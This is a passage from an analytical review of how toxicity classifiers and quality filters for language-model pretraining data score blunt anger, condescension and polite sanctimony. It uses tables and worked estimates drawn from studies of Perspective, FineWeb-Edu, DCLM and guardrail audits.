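The difference in score between the two clean versions would measure the effect of anger alone, and the difference between the two calm versions would measure the effect of profanity alone. With a few hundred complaints, a researcher could run this test on any open classifier in an afternoon. No known study has run it on the filters that developers use on pretraining data.

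Filters with better classifiers might still remove anger. The raters found the "#CLOWNS" comment considerably more toxic than Perspective's score implied. A filter whose classifier matched readers' judgments more closely would keep the friendly swearing but remove more hostile comments that contain no swearing.

This uncertainty matters for the claim about filters because the share of blunt anger a filter keeps depends on how much of that anger is profane. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of profane anger, 90% of clean anger and 95% of polite sanctimony. If all blunt anger were profane, the ratio of sanctimony's retention rate to anger's would be 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75. If only half were profane, the filter would keep 55% of the anger and the ratio would be about 1.7. The 95% is also an assumption, and testing it requires scores for text that is civil and contemptuous, such as the condescending remarks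 in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus.

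## How toxicity classifiers score condescension and civil moralizing

The Unhealthy Comments Corpus contains 44,355 reader comments from *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, labelled by 588 crowdworkers (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020, *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*). At least three crowdworkers read each comment, without seeing the article or the rest of the thread. They judged whether it had a place in a healthy online conversation and whether it had any of six features, including condescension. The questionnaire described a condescending comment as one that takes a superior attitude and implies that other commenters are ignorant, naive or childlike.

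| Label | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Condescending | 5.5% |
| Antagonistic (insulting, provoking or trolling) | 4.7% |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% |
| Dismissive | 3.1% |
| Hostile | 2.5% |
| Unfair generalization | 2.0% |
| Unhealthy overall | 7.5% |

Condescension was the most common of the six features and more than twice as common as hostility. When Price and colleagues compared the labels with toxicity scores from Perspective, the scores matched the labels for hostility and antagonism more closely than those for condescension. They concluded that condescension is largely separate from overt toxicity.

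This fits the claim that civil speech with a superior tone passes toxicity filters, but the evidence is limited because the correlations cover only comments with at least one of the six features. Suppose these comments consist of 30 hostile ones with an average toxicity score of 0.6, 40 condescending ones averaging 0.3, and 30 sarcastic ones averaging 0.1. The condescending comments average slightly less than the others (0.35), so condescension correlates negatively with toxicity. They could still score several times higher than ordinary, harmless comments. The correlations therefore suggest that a filter would remove hostile comments before condescending ones, but they don't show what share of either it would keep.

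A later analysis of the same comments, *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021), helps to explain the pattern. It used a sentiment tool that relies mainly on a dictionary of positive and negative words. On the tool's scale from −1 to 1, hostile comments averaged −0.18, condescending ones −0.04 and healthy ones +0.04. Scores between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral, so the typical condescending comment uses fairly neutral words. Some condescending comments are plainly rude, though, such as one quoted in the paper that includes "You're just another pouting SJW" (short for "social justice warrior", a term of abuse for progressives).

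### Readers who tolerate condescension

Price and colleagues found that annotators mostly accepted condescending comments as part of a healthy conversation. The "unhealthy" label correlated strongly with hostility and antagonism but hardly at all with condescension.

The annotators judged between 52% and 68% of comments with any of the six features to be healthy, according to bounds calculated from the label counts that Gilda and colleagues published. Two or more labels, counting "healthy" as a label, applied to 4,584 comments. These were either healthy comments with at least one feature or unhealthy comments with several. Only 2,205 unhealthy comments had any feature, so between 2,379 and 4,584 comments with a feature were judged healthy. The share for condescension alone is probably higher, since the annotators usually judged hostile comments unhealthy.

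Annotators made little connection between condescension and unhealthiness, even though the questionnaire told them at the start that condescension can lead to unhealthy conversations. Price and colleagues also warn that asking all the questions together may have encouraged annotators to link the features with unhealthiness, so the questionnaire should have made them stricter. Noisier labels can't explain why condescension differed from hostility, because agreement between annotators was the same for both.

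The people who rated Perspective's training comments may not have been equally tolerant of condescension, because they answered a different question. They judged whether a comment was rude or disrespectful, and a reader can find a remark disrespectful and still think it belongs in the discussion. If they were equally tolerant, Perspective's low scores for condescension accurately predict what readers think. A better classifier could then stop penalizing friendly swearing, but it wouldn't remove more condescension, because readers don't consider it toxic.

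A classifier can learn to detect condescension if it is trained on comments labeled for it. Price and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on their own labels. Given one condescending comment and one that wasn't, it ranked the condescending one higher about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for individual annotators. For hostility, the figures were 84% for BERT and 76% for annotators. Condescension is somewhat harder to detect than hostility, but a developer could make a reasonable start on filtering it out.

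### Patronizing language

Condescension is hard to classify partly because the same words can be friendly or condescending. Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, note that a remark between friends may be insulting when a customer says it to a shop assistant, and that condescension can include insincere praise. They collected Reddit comments that someone had quoted back and called condescending, and paid workers to check whether the accusation was about the quoted words. A model given only the quoted words had an F1 score of 0.65. Adding the earlier part of the comment raised it to 0.68. Wang and Potts take this as support for their view that context is decisive, but the gain is modest, and most of the information the model could use was in the quoted words.

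*TalkDown* has no toxicity scores. Neither does *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), the dataset that comes closest to polite sanctimony. It contains 10,637 paragraphs about vulnerable groups, such as refugees and homeless people, from news stories in 20 countries. Annotators judged 995 of them patronizing. In one category, "the saviour", the writer presents their own community as rescuers with the ability and moral duty to help people in need. One example is "They also have the right to love", because the writer grants a right that wasn't theirs to give. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) quotes another, in which a business leader asks of families with something to spare, "why not adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty?"

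In *PclGPT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran Perspective on patronizing text and hate speech in English and Chinese. In both languages, the patronizing text scored much lower than the hate speech. The English examples came from a competition based on *Don't Patronize Me!*, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of how Perspective scores polite sanctimony.

Patronizing news paragraphs can get low toxicity scores fairly easily, because Pérez-Almendros and colleagues excluded openly offensive or aggressive text from their definition of patronizing language, and edited news contains little swearing whatever the writer's attitude. It would be more useful to compare patronizing and ordinary paragraphs from the same newspapers. If both scored equally low, the superior attitude would have no effect on the score. If the patronizing ones scored a little higher, a strict filter might remove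 more of them.

Condescension on social media is often uncivil. *PclGPT* took some of its training data from *TalkDown* and used a dictionary of offensive words to remove aggressive exchanges. The condescending exchanges that remained are therefore more polite than the original set. A toxicity filter would have a similar effect on a web corpus, removing condescending text that contains swearing and keeping condescending text that doesn't.

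### Polite hostility

Researchers have studied polite hate speech much more than sanctimony. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, with over five million queries. Two of its four datasets consist mainly of explicit hate, such as slurs and threats. The other two focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, irony or coded language. One implicit example ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur. Perspective's results were as follows.

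| Dataset | Type of hate | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit, longer texts | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short texts | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Perspective missed far more of the implicit hate, as Twitch's AutoMod did in the experiment with private channels. Amazon's service similarly missed 51.9% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, compared with 8.1% in Civil Comments. The datasets differ in more than politeness, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

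How many hateful texts a classifier misses also depends on its threshold. In ToxiGen, three-quarters of the implicitly hateful texts scored below Perspective's cutoff, but a randomly chosen hateful text still had about an 83% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. A stricter filter may therefore catch civilly worded hate that a lenient one misses, and the same could be true of sanctimony.

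*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of their accounts had higher toxicity levels than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which earlier research describes as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility, and Perspective took many of these insults at face value. The result combines both kinds of error, since friendly insults raised the drag queens' scores and clean language lowered the white nationalists' scores.

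White supremacists may avoid profanity on purpose. For *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League (a US organization that fights antisemitism), Hemphill compared 274,668 posts on the white nationalist forum Stormfront with 755,807 tweets from an "alt-right" network and 509,982 ordinary Reddit comments. Profanity was common on Reddit and rare among the white supremacists, some of whom have openly said they try to look respectable. Hemphill concludes that Perspective flags too much profanity and misses polite white supremacist speech.

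That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of vocabulary and topics rather than on toxicity scores for the posts. Stormfront users also mention racial and religious groups often. "Jews" appears in about one in 20 of their posts, compared with one in 10,000 on Reddit. The names of some groups raise Perspective's scores by themselves, so these posts might score higher than their clean language suggests.

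Implicit hate speech belittles a group, and annotators of these datasets found it hateful, whereas polite sanctimony may contain nothing worse than self-praise. Classifiers that miss so much politely worded hate probably miss even more polite sanctimony, but none of these studies scored sanctimonious text.

### Contempt on the evening news

The best example of civil contempt with a moral theme comes from television. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied February 2019 transcripts of *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. They selected 219 passages of about 200 words, and two people rated each one from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil).

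In one MSNBC passage, a speaker explains the US Constitution's rules on spending to an absent President Trump: "I know he doesn't read, but perhaps someone could read" the relevant article to him. The speaker then accuses him of setting up an imperial presidency. People rated the passage 7.75 for incivility, while Perspective scored it 0.15. People rated two other sarcastic passages from the same show 7.5 and 7.63, and Perspective scored them 0.12 and 0.10. On Fox, a passage calling journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" had a rating of 8.13 and a Perspective score of 0.80.

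A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the Fox passage and keep all three from MSNBC, though people found them nearly as uncivil. This is what the claim predicts, since lecturing a president about the Constitution is at least close to sanctimony. The leniency comes from the classifier, because readers did notice the contempt. But Hede and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate Perspective's errors, and the raters judged tone, not whether the speakers presented themselves as morally superior.

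The averages for the three shows point the same way.

| Show | Incivility rated by people (1–10) | Average Perspective score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People rated MSNBC clearly less civil than PBS, but Perspective ranked them in the opposite order. Across all the passages, human and Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.51.

### Moral words that raise the score

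PBS scored too high partly because news programmes discuss terrible things. To find the words responsible, Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the shows into five neutral sentences, such as "Did he say WORD?", and scored the results. A word counted as an error trigger if it wasn't offensive and at least one of its sentences scored 0.5 or more. The triggers included "gay", "Muslim", "women", "feminism", "rape", "killed", "murdered" and "hypocrisy", a word sanctimonious people use a lot.

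Another 325 inoffensive words had a weaker effect, including "evil", "cruelty", "racism", "slavery", "heartless" and "disrespectful". Moral arguments often use words like these, so civil moralizing about race, sex or violence may score higher than civil writing about gardening. The effect of a single word can be tiny, because a word made the list if it averaged more than 0.11 across the five sentences, and ordinary words averaged 0.09.

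Longer passages seem to dilute the effect. Only one of the 200-word passages that people found civil or borderline scored above 0.5. Results were worse for single turns of speech. On PBS, an average of 1.41 turns per show reached 0.5, while a human reader marked only 0.29 per show as uncivil. A filter that scores sentences separately, as Dolma's does, could therefore remove more civil moral writing than one that averages over a page. But Dolma uses its own classifiers, which may respond to different language.

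These errors don't necessarily cancel out the advantage of polite sanctimony, because they depend on what the writer mentions. Compare two invented sentences, both free of swearing:

- "Two women told the company that their supervisor had raped them, and it did nothing."
- "I have always believed in treating every colleague with dignity, and I wish more people did."

The first is a civil complaint and contains two of the error triggers, "women" and "raped". The second is polite sanctimony and contains none, although "people" is on the list of weaker triggers. People usually have to name a serious wrong to complain about it, but they can praise their own principles in vague terms. A classifier with these triggers might therefore favour sanctimony over complaint even when both are equally polite. That would be a stronger bias than a preference for clean language. But a sanctimonious column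 about other people's racism would contain the same words as a sincere complaint about it. No known study has scored matched texts of this kind.

### What the stand-ins miss

Each of these substitutes for polite sanctimony has a different subject or target.

| Kind of text | Has to be about morality? | Has to be aimed at someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Condescension in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus | No | Yes, other commenters |
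| Condescension in *TalkDown* | No | Yes, a listener |
| The "saviour" category in *Don't Patronize Me!* | Usually | Yes, a vulnerable group |
| Implicit hate | No | Yes, a group |
| Polite sanctimony | Yes | No |

Condescension doesn't have to be about morality, but whether a comment is aimed at someone probably affects its toxicity score more than whether it moralizes. The words "you" and "your" slightly raised Perspective's scores, perhaps because so many abusive comments address someone directly, and condescending comments often use them. The payroll manager's line about having "always held myself to a higher standard of fairness" doesn't address or insult anyone, so this kind of sanctimony may pass even more easily than condescending comments do. The civil complaint about the same wages doesn't address anyone either, and there is no obvious reason it should score higher than the manager's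 line.

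## Quality filters and the kinds of writing they prefer

Quality filters often remove much more text than toxicity filters do. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used two popular quality filters to cut a corpus of 200 billion tokens to 30 billion. A filter that strict could greatly change the balance between blunt anger and polite sanctimony, even though nobody designed it to select for politeness.

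No known study has run a quality filter on matched samples of blunt anger and polite sanctimony. The example pages here are an angry forum post, a newspaper opinion column, a sermon and a charity's mission statement. The last three are likely places to find polite sanctimony, though many contain none. Any prediction about how a filter would score these pages is an inference from how the filter works and from results for similar pages.

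### Rules about length, repetition and symbols

The simplest quality filters only count things. DeepMind's researchers wrote the best-known set of rules for Gopher, a model from 2021, and developers still use it, for example in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, list the thresholds for English. To stay in the corpus, a page must have:

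- between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters
- fewer than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words
- fewer than 90% of its lines starting with a bullet point, and fewer than 30% ending in an ellipsis
- at least one letter in more than 80% of its words
- at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"
- little repetition (for example, duplicated lines can't make up more than 20% of the characters).

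These rules use no positive examples and don't check for swearing. "Pay us our fucking money" contains none of the eight common words, while the payroll manager's two sentences about fairness contain six. But a page needs only two of them, so almost any page of ordinary prose passes. Both texts are also far too short to be kept as separate pages.

Lucy and colleagues ran the rules on one page from each of 10.3 million websites. The length rule flagged 20% of pages, the repetition rules 13% and the common-word rule 10%. The limit on hash signs and ellipses flagged only 0.1%, so the rules probably remove few pages for angry punctuation.

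*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) adds a rule that removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and another that removes it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A thread of replies like "pay up" and "thieves" could fail both, while a column or a sermon would pass easily. But the rule about short lines removed only 3.7% of tokens, and a lot of that was probably navigation menus and product lists.

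### Resemblance to approved examples

A second design trains a classifier to distinguish text the developers approve of from ordinary web pages. OpenAI built such a filter for GPT-3 in 2020, using logistic regression. Like Dolma's toxicity classifiers, it gives each word a positive or negative weight and converts the combined weights into a score between 0 and 1. Here, a positive weight means the word is more typical of the approved text than of ordinary pages.

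In the version that Lucy and colleagues tested, the approved text consists of Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A swear word's weight therefore depends on whether it is more common in that text or on the ordinary web. Novels and pages popular on Reddit contain a fair amount of swearing, while the ordinary web has many shop and company sites that contain hardly any. "Fucking" could therefore raise a page's score. This is a guess based on the filter's design, and the real weight could be negative.

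OpenAI used the scores to sample pages, so even a page with a low score had a small chance of staying. Sampling makes a filter's bias less extreme than a fixed cutoff does. If every angry post scored 0.1 and every sanctimonious essay scored 0.3, a cutoff of 0.2 would remove all the posts and keep all the essays. If each page's chance of staying equalled its score, the filter would keep 10% of the posts and 30% of the essays.

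A more recent example is the classifier from DCLM, a 2024 open data project, which is one of the two filters that Wettig and colleagues used. It scores pages by their resemblance to approved examples, which are mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A filter trained on an assistant's replies might favour web pages that sound like an assistant, which would include calm, well-meaning advice and perhaps some sanctimony. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* also scores pages by their resemblance to approved examples.

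The approved examples used to train a quality classifier don't reliably predict which text it will keep. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that these classifiers work by removing poor text, and that the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the approved examples. One classifier had learned to score shorter texts higher only because its approved examples happened to be short.

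The choice of examples can also disadvantage some writers within a single genre. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3's filter on articles from high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. If people in poorer areas also complain more bluntly, the filter could remove their complaints for reasons unrelated to anger.

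### Predictability

A third kind of filter uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia and measures how well it predicts each page. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A low perplexity means a model trained only on Wikipedia can predict the text easily. Suppose four words in a five-word sentence each have a probability of 1 in 50, and the fifth is a swear word with a probability of 1 in 50,000. The perplexity is about 199, compared with 50 if the fifth word were as probable as the others. In a 25-word sentence, the same swear word would raise the perplexity only from 50 to about 66. Slang and misspellings have the same effect, so a filter like this probably penalizes short, angry posts more than the other two designs do.

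Lucy and colleagues compared a perplexity filter with a classifier, both trained on Wikipedia, and found that the two ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38). The classifier gave its highest scores to sites about subjects that Wikipedia covers well, such as research, film and music. The perplexity filter favoured sites about law, research and churches. It seems to favour fluent, standard prose, and sermons and solemn columns are usually written that way.

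### Ratings for educational value

The fourth design uses a language model to rate pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus from 2024, the developers had a version of Llama 3 score sample web pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. A common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3. *Gaperon* (2025) quotes the rating instructions, which ask for pages that could be useful "for teaching from primary school to grade school".

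Almost no angry posts would make good teaching material, and neither would a column about the decline of common decency. A sermon that explains a Bible passage might do better than one that scolds the congregation. *Gaperon*'s own classifier uses broader criteria, such as accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness to a general audience, so it would probably rate a well-written column higher.

Some developers apply educational scores more strictly as training goes on. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), one later phase used only the top 50% of content by educational score, and the next used the top 35%.

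In the best experiment on wording, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu educational classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6–7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting affected the scores from two other educational classifiers even more on average.

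The ratings seem to be part of the problem. Students following the same instructions rated 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. The researchers had picked pages where rewording made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

This is good evidence that an educational filter responds to style as well as substance. It doesn't show a preference for sanctimony, because Wikipedia style removes self-praise as well as insults. A Wikipedia-style version of the wage dispute would be neither angry nor sanctimonious. It might read, "The company withheld three weeks of wages from its employees."

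### Religious, political and activist sites

Lucy and colleagues also examined whose websites the filters favour. They chose sites with an "About" page, used that page to work out who ran the site, and scored another page from the same site. They tested six quality filters and four filters that identify English. For most filters that give scores, they recorded which pages came in the top and bottom 10%, so a group with no advantage would have about 10% of its pages in each.

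Some filters favoured church-related sites. The perplexity filter put 19% of their pages in its top tenth, and a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put 14% there. Church-related sites weren't among the ten most or least favoured topics for the other three quality classifiers, including the one modelled on GPT-3's.

These pages may have scored well for reasons other than religious belief, since atheists' pages also did well. One filter for identifying English placed 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 28% of pages by self-described atheists in its top tenth. The classifier modelled on GPT-3's placed 32% of the atheists' pages in its top tenth. People who mention their religious views in an online biography may write longer and more fluent prose than the average website owner.

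There is less evidence about politics. Among mayors' pages, 30% scored in the top tenth on the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. But no plainly political or activist topic, nor the role of "activist", was among the ten most or least favoured for any of the nine filters that use a trained model. The role of "feminist" appeared in one of these top or bottom tens, because 94% of feminists' pages passed a language filter that passed about 91% of all pages. These results show no sign that quality filters strongly favour or penalize activists.

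Some results count against the idea that quality filters favour institutional virtue. Nearly all the filters preferred individuals' pages to organizations'. The GPT-3-style classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organizations'. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, as mission statements often are.

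All five quality filters that use a trained model also gave somewhat lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, with correlations of about 0.2. A warehouse worker's angry page may therefore start at a slight disadvantage to a lawyer's sanctimonious one. All of these results describe who owns a website, though, not what is on each page. A page from a church's site may be a sermon or a list of service times.

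### Sixteen filters and African American Language

A filter can also treat the same way of speaking differently depending on where people use it. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American Language, which the C4 audit called African American English. On ordinary web pages, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove it than white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers whose positive examples came from Wikipedia.

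They then compared three sources of African American Language:

- **Conversations:** 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of everyday speech over both other sources.
- **Tweets:** 12 of the 16 favoured tweets over hip hop lyrics.
- **Hip hop lyrics:** these therefore came last with many of the filters.

Length probably explains part of the gap on web pages, since the pages in white mainstream English were about 50% longer. It can't explain the preference for conversation transcripts over lyrics, because the lyrics were about seven times as long. Deas and colleagues suggest that the transcripts contain less of the distinctive vocabulary of lyrics and social media. Swearing may be part of that vocabulary, but they didn't test it separately. They compared average scores, so the study doesn't show what share of each source a filter would remove.

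In their counts for finished corpora, texts that a dialect classifier labelled as African American Language made up about 0.03% of a sample from FineWeb, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from it. The labels are rough, and human readers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the labelled texts they checked from C4. Still, a filter meant to find good teaching material can apparently remove nearly all of one kind of writing without any rule against it.

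### Which formats gain and lose

The most useful evidence about blunt anger and polite sanctimony comes from Wettig and colleagues, who sorted their corpus into 24 formats and measured how each filter changed the mix of formats. Their professional nonfiction category includes editorials and essays, along with memoirs, obituaries and long reads.

| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
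|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Organizations' news and announcements | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organizations' "About" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter roughly halved the share of comment sections, while DCLM's increased it by half, perhaps because some of its positive examples came from Reddit. Both filters increased the share of professional nonfiction and reduced that of organizations' "About" pages, where mission statements usually appear. They also increased the shares of pages about religion and politics. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised religion from 4.8% to 8.1% and politics from 7.9% to 8.5%, while DCLM's raised them to 5.7% and 12.4%.

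These shares can be converted into rough retention rates, since each filter kept 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 15%. For comment sections under FineWeb-Edu's filter, the rate is

(4.4% × 30) / (8.3% × 200) ≈ 8%

For professional nonfiction, the same calculation gives about 31%. If all blunt anger were in comment sections and all polite sanctimony in professional nonfiction, the retention ratio would be about 3.9. The next table repeats this for other places where sanctimony might appear. It assumes that all the anger is still in comment sections and that the filter treats angry or sanctimonious pages like any others in the same format.

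| Where the sanctimony appears | Retention ratio, FineWeb-Edu | Retention ratio, DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Professional nonfiction | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Personal blogs | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Organizations' "About" pages | 1.6 | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, quality filtering has no single effect on blunt anger and polite sanctimony. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours sanctimony wherever it appears. DCLM's filter is close to neutral between anger and sanctimony in essays and editorials, but strongly favours anger over mission statements.

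The assumption about pages within a format is doubtful, particularly for DCLM. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages in the same mixture of topics and formats that each filter had produced. These models achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's, so DCLM's filter seems to depend more than FineWeb-Edu's on which pages it picks within each topic and format. It might keep many forum threads but choose the calm, explanatory ones.

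Putting the designs and results together gives the following guesses about each page's chances, compared with those of an average page.

| Filter | Positive examples | Angry forum post | Opinion column | Sermon | Mission statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's rules | None | Average, but poor if very short | Good | Good | Poor if very short |
| GPT-3's classifier | Wikipedia, books, pages linked on Reddit | Unclear | Good | Unclear | Poor |
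| DCLM's classifier | GPT-4 conversations, Reddit explanations | Unclear | Good | Good | Very poor |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Wikipedia | Poor | Good | Good | Unclear |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Pages rated as useful for schools | Poor | Unclear | Fairly good | Slightly poor |

The column's chances with FineWeb-Edu are unclear because the figures for professional nonfiction combine editorials with history essays and profiles, which teach more.

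Benchmark results may encourage developers to prefer opinion writing to forum discussions. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on single genres of web text and tested them on nine standard benchmarks, mostly about knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on "opinion", which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, ranked fourth of 12. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions clearly improved the results, while adding forum discussions to a broader mixture made them noticeably worse.

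The two genres are about equally common to begin with. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) labelled 5.4% of its English documents as opinion and 6.5% as interactive discussion. A developer who chose genres by benchmark scores might therefore keep sermons and drop arguments, even with no preference about tone. But Myntti and colleagues measured how useful each genre is for training, not what existing filters remove, and most of the "opinion" text may be product reviews and other writing with no moral content.

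### When both registers shrink

Educational filters are a serious problem for the claim that filtering makes a corpus more sanctimonious, because moralizing, like anger, isn't educational. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 8% of comment sections and 11% of personal blogs, compared with 15% of all text. Suppose all the anger is in comment sections, all the sanctimony is in blogs, and each makes up 2% of the corpus before filtering. After filtering, anger makes up about 1.1% and sanctimony about 1.4%. The ratio of sanctimony to anger has risen by a third, but both make up a smaller share of the corpus.

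The effect could be much stronger if the filter also penalizes moralizing within each format. If it kept 1% of the anger, 3% of the sanctimony and 15% of all text, the retention ratio of sanctimony to anger would be 3, but sanctimony's share of the corpus would fall from 2% to 0.4%. The training corpus would contain far less sanctimony overall but more of it for every angry passage, which would support the claim that filtering makes the corpus's moral speech more sanctimonious.

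The result is different if sanctimony is concentrated in essays and editorials. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept 31% of professional nonfiction and 15% of all text, which doubled that format's share of the corpus. Polite sanctimony in that format could therefore increase relative to all text as well as to anger. Even if the filter kept informative essays more often than sanctimonious ones, sanctimony's share would still grow unless sanctimonious pieces were only about half as likely to be kept as the rest of their format.

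A strict educational filter could also remove civil complaints. A tenant's calm post about a broken boiler teaches schoolchildren no more than an angry one does, and it probably appears in the same forum. An encyclopedia article about tenants' rights is much more likely to be kept, since the share of knowledge articles rose more than fourfold after filtering. A model trained on the filtered data may therefore learn about unpaid wages and bad landlords mostly from explanatory writing, with far fewer first-hand accounts.

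## What the combined filters leave in a training corpus

Developers run several filters one after another, so what survives depends on how strict each filter is and how much the filters overlap. For example, a toxicity filter on its own might remove 60 of 100 angry posts, and a quality filter on its own might remove 80. If their removals are independent, 8 posts survive both. If the quality filter removes all 60 posts that the toxicity filter would, 20 survive. If the two filters overlap as little as possible, no posts survive.

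Some filters remove much of the same text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran parts of a standard pipeline on a sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the text, a filter against repetition kept 45.3%, and a rule requiring common English words kept 50.4%. If these three were independent, they would together keep 6.4%. A pipeline with all three and several similar filters kept 13%, because the same junk tends to fail several of them. Deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier then cut that to 2.1%.

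### Toxic text that passes quality filters

Toxicity filters and quality filters seem to overlap much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web samples and measured how many mentions of known people each removed. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions. Two word lists removed between 0.4% and 4.2%, depending on the list and on the gender and origin of the people mentioned. Two quality classifiers removed between 11% and 45%, and so accounted for nearly all the removals.

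Both quality classifiers were somewhat more likely to keep a sentence if a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged it. The one trained to prefer Wikipedia articles kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper also gives this figure as 93.5%). The one trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

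This is a weak reason to doubt that quality filters reliably remove the anger that toxicity filters miss. It's weak because many of the flagged sentences matched sexual words on Shutterstock's list, and sentences about famous people often come from fluent news and entertainment writing. The sample wouldn't include a tenant's furious post about an unknown landlord.

Adding a second toxicity classifier can also remove much more text. Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and the open-source tool profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier did. A developer who used both would remove about 3,900 sentences, nearly 50% more than with the fastText classifier alone. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those.

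### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues later compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The filters were Shutterstock's word list, a list of slurs from the Hatebase database, Dolma's fastText classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The combined set contained 308,308 sentences from Common Crawl.

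Most of these systems agreed only weakly with each other. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. Shutterstock's list scored about 0.5 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters hardly agreed with any guardrail. Shutterstock's list was made for image searches, but it agreed with the modern guardrails more than the trained classifiers did. Sexual vocabulary may explain much of that.

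Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 (about 1.1%) for "representation and toxicity." This figure roughly indicates how much hostile text gets through a stack of filters, but it depends on MD-Judge's classifications and doesn't separate angry sentences from civil ones.

One example of civil hostility in the paper is a sentence that accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum as a "guise" to bring in foreigners for a "gargantuan voter drive". It contains no swearing or slurs, and all four filters passed it, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe. One of the study's human annotators wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political point of view.

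Two linguistics students annotated 500 sentences, deciding whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. Sixteen of their reasons for keeping sentences concerned first-person testimony, probably the category closest to a complaint by someone who has been wronged.

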